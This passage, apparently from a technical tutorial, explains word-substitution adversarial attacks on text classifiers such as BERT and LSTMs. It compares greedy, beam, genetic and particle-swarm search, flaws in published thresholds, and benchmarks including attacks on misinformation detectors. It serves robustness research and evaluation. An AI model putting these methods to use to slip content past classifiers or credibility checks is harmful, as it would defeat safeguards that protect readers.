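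If beam search had failed, it would have used at most 15 + 24 + 18 + 12 + 6 = 75 queries. Some of these are duplicates, because substituting "delightful" and then "animated" gives the same text as substituting them in the reverse order. The second round therefore produces only 23 different texts. The number of queries grows in proportion to b·W²·T.

Greedy search is beam search with a width of 1, and TextAttack's *Search Methods API Reference* describes it as a call to beam search with that setting. The default width is 8. A wider beam is less likely to discard a useful swap, but it still can. If two other single swaps had scored higher than "animated", a beam of width 2 would also have dropped it.

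HotFlip runs a beam search on its gradient estimates, so it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the victim for each text it extends. Ebrahimi and colleagues calculate that a search for r changes with a beam of width b needs on the order of b·r passes in each direction. Scoring every change exactly would take on the order of b·r·L·|V| queries, where L is the number of characters in the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet. With a beam of width 10 and an alphabet of 70 characters, a search for five changes to a 200-character text needs about 50 passes in each direction, compared with about 700,000 queries for exact scoring.

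The estimates can be poor because a gradient describes the victim's behaviour only very close to the current text, and Lei and colleagues point out that the vectors of two synonyms may be some distance apart. HotFlip limits the problem by recomputing the gradients after each change.

### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

Greedy search went wrong because two swaps did much more together than they did separately. Lei and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which each swap adds less the more swaps there already are. Let f(S) be the highest score that the attacker can reach by changing only words in the set S. Then f is submodular if, whenever a set A lies inside a larger set B and the word i is in neither,

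f(A ∪ {i}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {i}) − f(B)

In other words, allowing one more word to change raises the best score at least as much when few other words may change as when many may. The example sentence breaks this condition. Allowing "dialogue" to change raises the best score by 0.05 (from 0.05 to 0.10) when no other word may change, but by 0.35 (from 0.27 to 0.62) when "lively" may change too.

If f is submodular, greedy search with m swaps achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest gain that any m swaps could achieve. Lei and colleagues take this result from a 1978 theorem. The proof is based on the gap, at each step, between the current score and the best score that m swaps can reach. Adding all m words of the best solution to the current set would close the gap. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each word on its own must sum to at least the whole gap. At least one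 of the m words therefore closes at least 1/m of it, and greedy search picks a word that does at least as well. After m steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original, which is a quarter for two swaps and rises towards 1/e, about 37%, as m increases.

The guarantee applies only to the score, so the attack can still fail. In the example, the best pair of swaps gains 0.57. If f had been submodular, greedy search would have achieved at least three quarters of that gain after two swaps, for a score of about 0.48. That is much higher than the 0.36 it actually reached, but still too low to change the label.

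The search that attackers run also differs from the one the theorem covers. f(S) is defined by the best combination of substitutes for the words in S, so a greedy step that follows the theorem may revise earlier substitutes, while ordinary greedy search keeps them. The two are the same only if the best substitute for one word doesn't depend on whether or how the others are replaced.

Lei and colleagues prove that f is submodular for two simplified classifiers. The first is a convolutional network, in which each of several filters looks for a pattern in a short window of words. The network keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the text and outputs a weighted sum of these responses. The theorem requires that:

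- the network has no dropout (randomly switching off units) and no final softmax layer;
- the windows don't overlap;
- none of the output weights is negative;
- no swap under consideration lowers any filter's response.

In the simplest case, each window is one word and each word has one substitute. A swap then raises a filter's maximum response only if the new word's response exceeds the current maximum, which gets harder as other swaps raise that maximum.

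With longer windows, these conditions don't guarantee diminishing returns for single-word swaps. Suppose a filter's response is 1.5 for one pair of words and 0 for another, and swapping either word of the second pair adds 1. The first swap raises the second pair's response to 1, which leaves the output unchanged because the maximum is still 1.5. The second swap raises it to 2 and increases the output by 0.5. Lei and colleagues extend their proof to longer windows by treating each window as a single unit, but a word-swapping attack changes one word at a time.

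The other classifier is a recurrent network, which reads the words in order and carries a hidden state from each word to the next. Here the hidden state must be a single number, the weights on it and on the output must be positive, and the activation function must be non-decreasing and concave, meaning that its slope never increases as its input grows. None of the usual activation functions is concave everywhere. Sigmoid and tanh are concave only for positive inputs, and ReLU's slope increases at zero.

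Real classifiers don't meet these conditions. Even the LSTM that Lei and colleagues attacked had 512 hidden units, and their convolutional network kept 5% dropout on during the attack. The theorems therefore describe victim models on which greedy search would do well, but they don't cover BERT or a normal LSTM. In Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, greedy search was usually close behind beam search. They suggested that attacks on transformers such as BERT may be approximately submodular, but left the question for future work.

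### Ranking the words first

Greedy search uses many of its queries to retest the same words in every round. Word importance ranking avoids this by choosing the order of the words once. The search then takes each word in that order, tries all T substitutes in the current text, and keeps the best one before moving on. Ranking by deletion takes W queries and the swaps take at most W·T, so the example sentence needs at most 5 + 15 = 20 queries. The number of queries grows in proportion to W·T, so doubling the length of the text doubles it.

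The methods of ranking differ in what they measure and in what they cost.

**Unknown token (UNK).** The attacker replaces each word in turn with a marker for a word outside the victim's vocabulary, then ranks the words by how far each replacement lowers the victim's confidence. Gao and colleagues introduced this ranking for DeepWordBug. They also proposed rankings that use only part of the text. To score "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", one compares the victim's outputs on "This is definitely my favorite" and "This is definitely my". Another compares its outputs on "favorite restaurant" and "restaurant", and a third combines the two comparisons.

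To rank words by importance, TextFooler deletes each word instead of masking it. If the deletion changes the victim's label, Jin and colleagues also add the rise in the new label's probability to the word's importance. This can change the order when there are three labels, but not when there are two, because a word whose deletion changes the label then already ranks above every word whose deletion doesn't. TextAttack omits the extra term and ranks words by 1 − F_y after deletion.

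**PWWS.** For each word i, Ren and colleagues compute the saliency S_i, which is the fall in confidence when the word becomes unknown, and ΔP_i, the fall when its best substitute replaces it. The word's priority is

H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i, where softmax(S)_i = e^(S_i) / Σ_k e^(S_k)

The softmax reduces the effect of differences in saliency. A word with a saliency of 0.4 gets only 1.35 times the weight of a word with a saliency of 0.1, so ΔP usually matters more.

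The **gradient** method ranks words by the size of the victim's gradient at each word's vector. This measures how sensitive the victim is to each word, but doesn't check whether any allowed substitute would exploit that sensitivity.

**Random.** The attacker shuffles the words. Yoo and colleagues included this to test whether the order matters at all.

In the example, random order takes at most 15 queries, and gradient ranking takes at most 15 plus one backward pass. PWWS needs more queries because it tries every substitute before it makes any swap. In Ren and colleagues' original version, the ranking takes 5 + 15 queries. By then the attack has chosen a substitute for each word, so it needs only one more query per replacement, which brings the total to 25. Yoo and colleagues used the same order but tried the substitutes again on the current text, as in the other rankings, which raises the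 maximum to 35.

That is still below the 45 for greedy search, but greedy search needs fewer queries when an attack is easy. If one swap is enough, greedy search finds it within 15 queries, while PWWS uses 20 before making its first change. The order of growth, W·T or W²·T, is therefore a poor guide to which method needs fewer queries on short texts.

All the savings come from never updating the ranking, but this can make the search fail. In the example, deletion ranks "charming" as the most important word. The search swaps it for "delightful" and can't succeed after that, so it fails just as greedy search did, but with 20 queries instead of 45. A random order would find the winning pair one time in three, when "lively" and "dialogue" both come before "charming", provided that swaps of the other two words don't interfere. A good ranking should still help on average, but not on every text.

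Small implementation details also affect the number of queries and the result. TextFooler's original algorithm scores every word and only then discards the stopwords, so a 12-word sentence with five changeable words would need 12 queries for the ranking and 27 in all. If several substitutes change the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, even if another has a higher score. If no substitute lowers the victim model's confidence, it leaves the word unchanged. For very long inputs, TextAttack's *search methods* page lists an option to consider only the first N words, which limits both the number of queries and where the attack can make changes.

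Lei and colleagues designed a compromise between ranking and greedy search. Their method uses gradients to pick the five most sensitive words, tries combinations of substitutes for them, keeps the best text and repeats. A version that picked two words at a time would try 4² − 1 = 15 combinations in each round of the example, and it would find "animated" and "talk" if the gradients selected those two words. In tests, the method fooled their convolutional network more often than one-word-at-a-time greedy search did, and it took less time. Lei and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to the dropout noise, which can hide the effect of a single swap.

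### The genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm works on many altered texts at once and combines them. Alzantot and colleagues used a population of 60 texts for up to 20 rounds, which they call generations:

1. To make each starting text, the algorithm chooses a word of the original at random, favouring words with many close neighbours. It tries the available substitutes and keeps the best one. This is the mutation step.
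2. The algorithm scores all 60 texts. If one of them fools the victim, the attack ends.
3. The best text passes unchanged into the next round, so the top score never falls.
4. To fill each of the other 59 places, the algorithm draws two parents, with higher-scoring texts more likely to be chosen. It builds a child by taking each word from one parent or the other with equal probability. This is the crossover step.
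5. Each child goes through the mutation step, and the algorithm returns to step 2.

Crossover lets the algorithm combine swaps that it found separately. In the example, about 12 of the 60 starting texts would contain "animated" and another 12 would contain "talk". If the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the score, about 8% of the pairs in the first round would join one text of each kind. A quarter of their children would inherit both swaps, so you would expect about one of the 59 children to contain the winning pair. The trap does less harm here because texts without "delightful" stay in the population.

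Each mutation tries T substitutes for one word, so g rounds with a population of p take on the order of g·p·T queries. This estimate doesn't depend on the text's length. For the example it gives 20 × 60 × 3 = 3,600 queries, more than three times the number of possible texts. A full run would have to repeat many texts, and trying all 1,023 would take fewer queries. Population methods make sense only for much larger search spaces.

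The formula is also a little too low for TextAttack's version, which queries the victim about each child before mutating it and so adds one query per child. If no substitute for the chosen word improves the score, the algorithm tries another word, so one mutation can take many more than T queries. Default settings also differ between toolkits. OpenAttack's genetic attacker has a default population of 20 instead of the original 60, which cuts the formula's query count to a third.

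### Particle swarm optimisation

Particle swarm optimisation also keeps a population of texts, but it has no parents or children. Its inventors based it on how birds flock. Each text is a "particle" with a position and a velocity, and it moves towards both its own best position so far and the best position any particle has reached.

The original method moves points through continuous space, so Zang and colleagues had to adapt it to text. In their version, a position is a whole text, and each particle has a separate velocity v for every word. The velocity determines the probability of copying that word from a better text. They used 60 particles and up to 20 rounds:

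1. Each particle starts as the original text with one word swapped.
2. The algorithm records each particle's own best text so far and the swarm's best text so far. It stops if any current text fools the victim.
3. It updates the velocity for each word with the formula v ← ωv + (1 − ω)(I_own + I_swarm). Here I_own is +1 if the particle's current word differs from the word in its own best text and −1 if they are the same. I_swarm makes the same comparison with the swarm's best text.
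4. The particle may move towards its own best text, and then towards the swarm's best. In each move, it copies each word with probability sigmoid(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).
5. The particle may also mutate, and the algorithm returns to step 2.

The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search. At the start, a word that has a velocity of 0 and differs from both best texts gets a new velocity of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the particle copies the better word with a probability of about 60% in each move. Near the end, the new velocity is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the probability is about 83%.

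As the search proceeds, the chance of a particle moving towards its own best text falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while the chance of it moving towards the swarm's best rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Particles therefore explore separately at first and later gather around the swarm's best text.

Zang and colleagues also reduce the chance of mutation as more words in a text are changed. The probability is 1 − 2E/D, or zero if that is negative, where E is the number of changed words and D is the length of the text. The six-word example sentence would have a 67% chance of mutating after one change, a 33% chance after two, and no chance after three.

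In Zang and colleagues' printed formula, I_own and I_swarm have the opposite signs, which would make a particle less likely to copy a word from the best texts where its own word differs. TextAttack's code uses the signs given above. But a user's report on GitHub quotes a version of that code in which the call to the moving function passes the two texts in reverse order. The particle would then start from the best text and copy its own words back into it, so where it should have a 60% chance of taking the better word, it would lose that word with the same probability.

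Mutation uses most of the queries. Zang and colleagues describe it as a random substitution, but TextAttack's version tries every substitute for every word, finds the best one for each, and then picks one of these at random, favouring those that raise the score most. That takes W·T queries for each particle in each round, or on the order of g·p·W·T in total. For the example, the formula gives 20 × 60 × 5 × 3 = 18,000 queries. A code comment describes this step as "very slow".

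TextAttack has since added a variant called LEAP. It draws starting velocities from a distribution that occasionally produces very large jumps, and it adjusts ω separately for each particle.

### Checking texts that the search itself creates

Crossover combines the changes of two parents, so a child can exceed a limit on changed words that both parents met. A particle's move can do the same. Both operations can also break other rules about the whole text, such as a minimum sentence similarity. They rarely break rules about single words, such as a limit on the distance between two word vectors, because each swap in the new text has already met those rules.

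If a child fails TextAttack's check, the genetic search repeats the crossover with new random choices, up to 20 more times. If every attempt fails, it replaces the child with one of the two parents, chosen at random. Constraints that compare a text with its previous version use one of the parents as that version.

The retries usually produce a child that satisfies a cap on changed words. If the cap is two and the parents have each changed two different words, the child inherits each of the four changes with probability ½, so it stays within the cap 11 times out of 16. The chance of 21 failures in a row is negligible. The particle swarm search uses the same procedure, except that a particle stays where it is if none of its attempted moves is valid. Neither search makes extra queries to the victim model for these retries.

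The search methods run these checks by default, but the recipe for the original genetic attack turns the crossover check off. The recipe therefore searches a different space from the default genetic search, even under the same constraints, because it can pass through texts that the default search would reject.

### The costs side by side

The table gives the order of growth for each method. The example column gives the exact maximum number of queries for the ranking, greedy and beam searches. Its other figures come from the formulas, with a population of 60 and 20 rounds.

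| Search method | Order of growth | Example: 5 words, 3 substitutes | Longer text: 100 words, 8 substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word importance ranking | W·T | 20 (by deletion) | 800 |
| Greedy | W²·T | 45 | 80,000 |
| Beam search | b·W²·T | 75 (width 2) | 640,000 (width 8) |
| Genetic algorithm | g·p·T | 3,600 | 9,600 |
| Particle swarm | g·p·W·T | 18,000 | 960,000 |

The genetic algorithm needs far more queries than greedy search on a short sentence, but its formula doesn't depend on the length of the text. It needs fewer queries than greedy search when W² exceeds g·p = 1,200, or above about 35 changeable words, and fewer than a beam search of width 8 above about 12. Particle swarm has to work through every word for every particle, so by these formulas it needs more queries than greedy search until the text has 1,200 changeable words.

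These query counts are for a search that runs to the end. Measured counts are often far lower, because most successful attacks stop after a few swaps and many words have fewer than T valid substitutes. An attack that fails tends to use its full allowance. Stricter constraints can therefore raise or lower the average count, since they leave fewer candidates to try but also make the search more likely to run to the end without success.

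## Why can two published success rates not be compared directly?

Constraints affect the success rate as well as the query count. An attack can succeed on a text only if S(x) contains at least one altered text that fools the victim model. The share of inputs for which S(x) contains such a text is a ceiling on the success rate, whatever the search method. The share of those solvable inputs on which the search succeeds is its hit rate. So:

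success rate = ceiling × hit rate

For a given victim model and set of inputs, the transformation and the constraints determine the ceiling. Suppose one attack has strict constraints, a ceiling of 50% and a hit rate of 90%, so its success rate is 45%. Another has looser constraints, a ceiling of 90% and a hit rate of 60%, so its success rate is 54%. The second attack looks better although its search is much worse. Papers report only the success rate, which is the ceiling multiplied by the hit rate, because measuring the ceiling would generally mean trying every text in S(x).

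Loosening a constraint adds texts to S(x) and removes none, so the ceiling cannot fall. The hit rate, however, can rise or fall. In the example sentence "The charming actors deliver lively dialogue", greedy search failed because it began with "delightful". If a rule had banned every substitute for "charming", the search would have begun with "animated", added "talk" and succeeded. Still, Yoo and colleagues expect looser rules to raise the success rate, because more candidates give the search a better chance of finding one that works.

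Morris and colleagues name two papers that compared a new attack with the genetic attack without accounting for differences in the candidates each attack allowed. In one of them, the TextFooler paper, the new attack filtered candidates with a sentence encoder, while the genetic attack used a language model. Neither filter is a looser version of the other, so you can't tell from their descriptions which attack had more candidates to search. Morris and colleagues later compared the two search methods under the same constraints.

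Yoo and colleagues consider the other case more severe. In 2019, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues built an attack that uses Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which proposes random edits and accepts or rejects each one according to a calculated probability. They claimed it was better than the genetic attack, but unlike the genetic attack, it had no constraint to preserve the meaning of the text. Yoo and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because they could not replicate its results.

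Ren and colleagues and Zang and colleagues are exceptions, because each group compared search methods in the same search space. But each paper tested only a few methods.

### Thresholds on paper and in code

Two attacks can differ even when their papers state the same threshold, because an attack's code may apply a different threshold from the one in its paper. TextAttack's developers found several such cases while rebuilding attacks and recorded them in comments in the recipes.

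Most of these thresholds limit the angle θ between two vectors representing two words or two sentences. Cosine similarity is cos θ, and angular similarity is 1 − θ/π, with θ in radians. Both equal 1 when the vectors point the same way, but they fall at different rates as the angle grows, so a threshold of 0.9 allows a different maximum angle under each measure. Converting the thresholds to degrees shows whether each mistake loosened or tightened the constraint.

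| Test | Intended limit | Limit in the code | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, words | 45.6° (cosine 0.7) | 60° (cosine 0.5) | Looser |
| TextFooler, sentences | 90° (angular 0.5) | 28.6° | Stricter |
| BAE's own code, sentences | 36.9° (cosine 0.8) | 11.5° | Stricter |
| BAE in TextAttack, sentences | 11.5° (angular 0.936) | 20.6° (cosine 0.936) | Looser |

Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as TextFooler's minimum similarity between an old word and a new one. According to the TextFooler recipe in TextAttack, the released code and some test results show that the threshold was 0.5. Because the attack considers at most 50 neighbours per word, the lower threshold adds candidates only for words with fewer than 50 neighbours at a similarity of 0.7 or above. The added candidates are less similar to the old word than the rest.

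The sentence test has an arithmetical mistake. The intended rule, going by the recipe's comments, was a minimum angular similarity of 0.5:

1 − θ/π ≥ 0.5, so θ ≤ π/2, or 90°

TextFooler's code leaves out the division by π:

1 − θ ≥ 0.5, so θ ≤ 0.5 radians, or about 28.6°

TextAttack sets the threshold to 1 − 0.5/π = 0.8408 to reproduce the behavior of Jin and colleagues' code with the correct angular similarity formula. This allows an angle of up to 0.5 radians, or about 29°. Jin and colleagues describe the measure as cosine similarity, and a reader who followed that description with a threshold of 0.5 would allow 60°. The same threshold in the correct angular formula would allow 90°, so the code is stricter than both.

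TextFooler's two slips, a looser word test and a tighter sentence test, work against each other, and their combined effect depends on the text. On a movie review of under 15 words, TextAttack's recipe skips the sentence test, so only the looser word test matters. On a long review, the tighter sentence test may outweigh the looser word test. The recipe also lets nouns and verbs replace each other, although Jin and colleagues wrote that the part of speech must stay the same.

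BAE has the same missing π as TextFooler because Garg and Ramakrishnan built on TextFooler's code. Their stated minimum of 0.8 became 1 − θ ≥ 0.8, which allows only 0.2 radians. TextAttack's developers noticed this and correctly calculated the equivalent angular threshold as 1 − 0.2/π = 0.936. But their BAE recipe applies this threshold to cosine similarity, which allows almost twice the intended angle. In the code of TextAttack's *Sentence Encoder Class*, the cosine and angular settings call different formulas. TextAttack's Universal Sentence Encoder constraint uses angular similarity by default, so leaving the setting out would have given the right limit. Morris and colleagues printed the same threshold and cosine setting in their 2020 paper, and the mismatch probably affected the results there.

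BERT-ATTACK used different minimum sentence similarities for different datasets. One of its authors told the developers of TextAttack that the minimum was between 0.4 and 0.7 for datasets like IMDB, and between 0 and 0.2 for datasets like MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI. TextAttack uses a minimum cosine similarity of 0.2 for every dataset, which allows an angle of up to 78.5° and is much looser than the original for long reviews.

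Attacks can also apply a similarity threshold at different times. BERT-ATTACK removed dissimilar texts after the attack had finished, whereas TextAttack rejects them during the search. If the first text to fool the victim model is too dissimilar to the original, a filter at the end turns the attack into a failure, while a filter during the search lets the attack continue and perhaps find another text. The same threshold can therefore produce a higher success rate when the attack applies it during the search.

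### Small steps that add up

TextFooler's recipe compares each new text with the previous one, which lets the meaning drift. In the original paper, Jin and colleagues say they compare each altered text with the source, but their pseudocode compares it with the current text, which already includes the earlier changes.

Consider these four descriptions of a film:

1. a brilliant, moving and funny film
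2. a clever, moving and funny film
3. a clever, sentimental and funny film
4. a clever, sentimental and odd film

An attack can replace one word at a time with another of roughly similar meaning until a text that began as clear praise no longer reads that way. A test that compares neighbouring versions might accept every change. A test that compares each version with the first is more likely to stop the attack before the end.

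If each step may move the sentence vector by up to α, k steps can move it by up to kα. With TextFooler's limit of 28.6°, two changes could take the text 57° from the original, and four could take it past 90°, where the cosine similarity is zero. This is the worst case, since separate changes usually move the vector in different directions. But TextFooler changes about thirteen words in a full-length review, which gives it many steps over which the vector can drift. If the test compared each new text with the original, the limit would remain 28.6° however many words changed.

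TextFooler and BAE compare only a 15-word window of the text. Changes outside the window don't count, so even a comparison with the original may miss changes that accumulate across a long review.

One of BAE's authors told TextAttack's developers that BAE also used the previous text as its reference. Garg and Ramakrishnan had kept most of TextFooler's settings to make the comparison between the two attacks fair. TextAttack's BAE recipe allows a larger angle than BAE's own code, but it measures that angle from the original text, which is a stricter test.

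### The same attacks, rebuilt

Morris and colleagues' reproduction table gives an idea of how much this matters. It has 18 cases with both a published success rate and a rate from TextAttack. TextAttack's rate is higher in 14, lower in three and the same in one. Some of the larger differences are below. AG News, which appears twice, consists of short news items that a model sorts into four topics.

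| Attack | Victim model and texts | Published rate | TextAttack's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | LSTM, IMDB | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| BAE | LSTM, IMDB | 73.2% | 88.8% |
| BAE | BERT, MR | 48.3% | 61.5% |
| DeepWordBug | LSTM, AG News | 72.5% | 83.4% |
| Particle swarm | BERT, SNLI | 78.9% | 91.8% |
| TextFooler | BERT, IMDB | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| TextFooler | BERT, AG News | 86.7% | 79.5% |

The differences are large enough to reverse a ranking. On IMDB with an LSTM as the victim, the genetic attack is 24 points ahead of BAE in the published figures but 16 points behind it in TextAttack.

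The faster variant's stricter language-model test plausibly explains the genetic attack's lower rate. The variant considers up to five words of context and compares each new word with the original word, whereas the first version compared it with the latest replacement. Morris and colleagues used only 100 reviews for IMDB because some attacks took more than four days to run on 1,000. The 73.0% therefore has a margin of error of about nine points, which is far too small to explain the gap.

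Their explanation for BAE is less convincing. Garg and Ramakrishnan trained their LSTMs with counter-fitted embeddings, which should make those models harder to fool with synonyms, while TextAttack's LSTMs use ordinary embeddings. The different embeddings might explain part of the gap for LSTMs, although BAE gets its new words from BERT and not from a list of counter-fitted neighbours. They can't explain the 13-point gap on MR, where the victim was BERT in both cases.

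The sentence threshold is another possible cause. TextAttack's recipe allows 20.6° where BAE's own code allowed 11.5°, and a looser limit should raise the success rate. But the comparison with the original text should lower the rate, and the two BERT models were not identical. Rerunning the recipe with angular similarity would show how much of the 13-point difference comes from the looser limit.

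### A ranking of packaged attacks

Zeng and colleagues removed two of these differences when they tested OpenAttack's 15 attacks against the same BERT model, on 1,000 SST-2 sentences that it had classified correctly. TextFooler succeeded on 90%, BERT-ATTACK on 87%, the particle swarm attack on 82%, PWWS on 78%, BAE on 77% and the genetic attack on only 36%.

Each attack used its own source of words and its own rules, so the genetic attack's lower success rate doesn't show that a genetic algorithm is a poor way to search. The genetic attack originally capped changes at 20% of the words, which allows only three in a 17-word sentence, and it had far fewer neighbours to choose from than TextFooler. Even a perfect search of the genetic attack's space might do worse than TextFooler's simple search of its own.

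The limit of 500 queries per text also hurts some attacks more than others. TextFooler needed 130 on average, whereas population methods often need far more than 500. But the limit probably doesn't explain all of the genetic attack's failures. If its average of 242 queries includes failed attempts, at most 48% of its attempts can have used all 500. Since 64% failed, at least 16% of attempts must have failed with queries left. One possible explanation is a shortage of valid substitutes, which would be a property of the search space.

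Morris and colleagues also attacked BERT on SST-2, so the two toolkits' results can be set side by side. TextFooler, the particle swarm attack and the genetic attack rank in the same order in both. But DeepWordBug beat BAE by 81.3% to 66.6% in TextAttack and lost to it by 46% to 77% in OpenAttack. The query limit is unlikely to explain DeepWordBug's low rate in OpenAttack, since the attack needed only 22 queries on average.

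OpenAttack and TextAttack both implement BAE, but the two versions share little beyond the name and a general idea. OpenAttack's version is adapted from BERT-ATTACK's code and can insert words as well as replace them, while TextAttack's recipe only replaces words.

### Putting quality into the score

One alternative is to drop the similarity threshold and score each successful attack for quality. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) do this in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*. Their benchmark, BODEGA, is built on OpenAttack and covers four kinds of misinformation detection: recognising hyperpartisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. They argue that no threshold can guarantee that the correct label stays the same, especially in a subtle task like judging credibility.

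The BODEGA score for an altered text is a product of three numbers:

BODEGA = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the attack changes the victim model's label and 0 if it doesn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning, and runs from 0 to 1. Character similarity is 1 minus the number of character edits divided by the length of the longer text. An attack's overall score is the average of its scores over all inputs, with failures counted as 0.

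Turning "Perfect performance by the actor" into "Spotless performance by the actor" takes six character edits, and the longer version has 33 characters, so the character similarity is 1 − 6/33 = 0.82. If BLEURT gave the pair 0.9, the score would be 1 × 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.74.

The BODEGA score makes it easy to spot attacks that destroy the text. SCPN, which paraphrases whole sentences, changed the victim's label for 82% of news articles, averaged over four victim models, second only to BERT-ATTACK's 90%. But SCPN's articles had an average semantic similarity of 0.09 and a character similarity of 0.02, so its BODEGA score rounded to 0.00, compared with 0.56 for BERT-ATTACK.

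Attacks with similar overall scores can also differ in how often they succeed and how well they preserve meaning. On the same news articles, PWWS scored 0.37 and BAE scored 0.36, but PWWS changed the label for 79% of the articles with a semantic similarity of 0.48, while BAE changed it for 60% with a similarity of 0.61. Someone who needs every altered article to read well would prefer BAE, while someone who can discard the bad ones might prefer PWWS.

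The BODEGA score also does not separate the effect of search from that of constraints, because each attack still has its own source of replacement words and its own constraints. Looser constraints can still raise the score by turning failures into successes, since a failed attack scores 0 and any successful text, however poor, raises the average. Loosening a constraint lowers the score only if it leads the attack to choose worse texts where it would have succeeded anyway.

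Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024) show in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* that a larger search space can raise an attack's success rate even when the search procedure stays the same. They lowered the minimum score for a substitute word in OpenAttack's version of BERT-ATTACK from 0.3 to 0.2 and doubled the number of substitutes from 36 to 72. Against BERT on the propaganda task, the success rate rose from 69% to 80% and the BODEGA score from 0.43 to 0.49, while semantic similarity fell from 0.68 to 0.67. The BODEGA score rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and victim they tested and stayed the same in the other.

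They did this work for a competition described in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Six teams attacked three victim models in five areas of misinformation detection, and the organisers ranked them by average BODEGA score. OpenFact came first with 0.75, and SINAI last with 0.35.

For one of the 15 combinations, which paired fact-checking with a version of the language model RoBERTa trained to resist attacks, people also judged whether 100 successful attacks from each team had preserved the text's meaning. The last column below is the product of the two before it, and estimates how often a team both fooled the victim and preserved the meaning.

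| Team | BODEGA score | Fooled the victim | Successes that kept their meaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The two teams with the highest BODEGA scores almost never preserved the meaning. OpenFact's method changed details such as times and places, which matter a great deal in fact-checking. Changing 1990 to 1991 edits only one character, but it can make a true claim false. OpenFact's texts had an average BLEURT similarity of 0.82, not far below the 0.89 for SINAI's, although people accepted 11% of OpenFact's texts and 99% of SINAI's.

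SINAI replaced letters with lookalikes, which left the words the same. The judges were asked only about meaning, but a real reader might distrust a post with oddly shaped letters. The organisers had also chosen fact-checking because they expected automatic measures to work poorly on it, so the disagreement may be smaller for news or propaganda. The judgements were fairly noisy, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 between the first two judges of each pair (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but not noisy enough to explain a difference between 11% and 99%.

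## Did TextFooler beat the genetic attack by searching better?

Human judgements can also help set an attack's thresholds before it runs. Morris and colleagues used them this way in *Reevaluating*, which tested whether TextFooler beat the genetic attack because of its search method. Jin and colleagues had reported that TextFooler's success rate was less than three points higher on IMDB, but on SNLI it was 95.8%, compared with 70.0% for the genetic attack.

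The SNLI figures are particularly hard to compare because the attacks had different target models and goals. Alzantot and colleagues attacked a simple network that adds up the word vectors in each sentence, while Jin and colleagues attacked InferSent, a recurrent network. The genetic attack had to turn "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse, but TextFooler could stop at any wrong label.

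### Did the attacks follow their own rules?

Morris and colleagues first checked whether the two attacks produced valid texts. Word-swapping attacks like these are supposed to satisfy all four kinds of rule, on meaning, grammar, overlap and suspicion. Attacks that misspell words don't have to preserve grammar, and attacks that paraphrase have no limit on overlap.

The requirement to preserve meaning is usually a proxy for keeping the correct label unchanged. Morris and colleagues note that this proxy fails when the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English, because replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. For movie reviews, the proxy is fairly reliable.

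A computer can measure overlap directly, so Morris and colleagues tested the other three. They ran TextFooler against BERT on 1,000 texts each from IMDB, Yelp and MR, and the genetic attack against an LSTM. For each combination of attack and dataset, they picked 100 successful texts at random and paid ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate each one. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed 4, or "agree", as the minimum score for a valid text.

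Both attacks fell well short of it. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. TextFooler's averages ranged from 3.05 on Yelp to 3.41 on IMDB. The workers often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten gave the most common answer. The score of any single text is therefore rough, but the averages are more reliable because they use a thousand ratings per dataset.

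Some of the failures are easy to see. TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, which is arguably correct for the new text.

Jin and colleagues had reported much better ratings for TextFooler. Their judges rated each altered sentence as similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0) to the original, and the average on MR was 0.91. Morris and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to the question the judges were asked. People tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, and a sentence with two or three words swapped still shares most of its words with the original, even if its meaning has changed. That explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different texts. Jin and colleagues' judges rated MR sentences that fooled an LSTM.

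Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors people rarely make. Across 3,115 pairs of texts, LanguageTool flagged "a" before a plural noun, as in "a grates, lanky flick", 294 times in the altered texts and 20 times in the originals. It flagged wrong verb forms after "to", as in "want to knew", 123 times in the altered texts and twice in the originals.

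To test whether TextFooler's changes looked suspicious, they mixed altered and genuine sentences from the MR movie-review dataset and asked workers which were which. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 57% of TextFooler's sentences as altered and mistook 19% of the genuine ones for altered.

### Thresholds from surveys

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which uses TextFooler's search method with stricter constraints. To set the threshold for word similarity, they asked people whether replacing one given word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. They grouped the word pairs by cosine similarity, in steps of 0.02, and chose 0.9 as the minimum.

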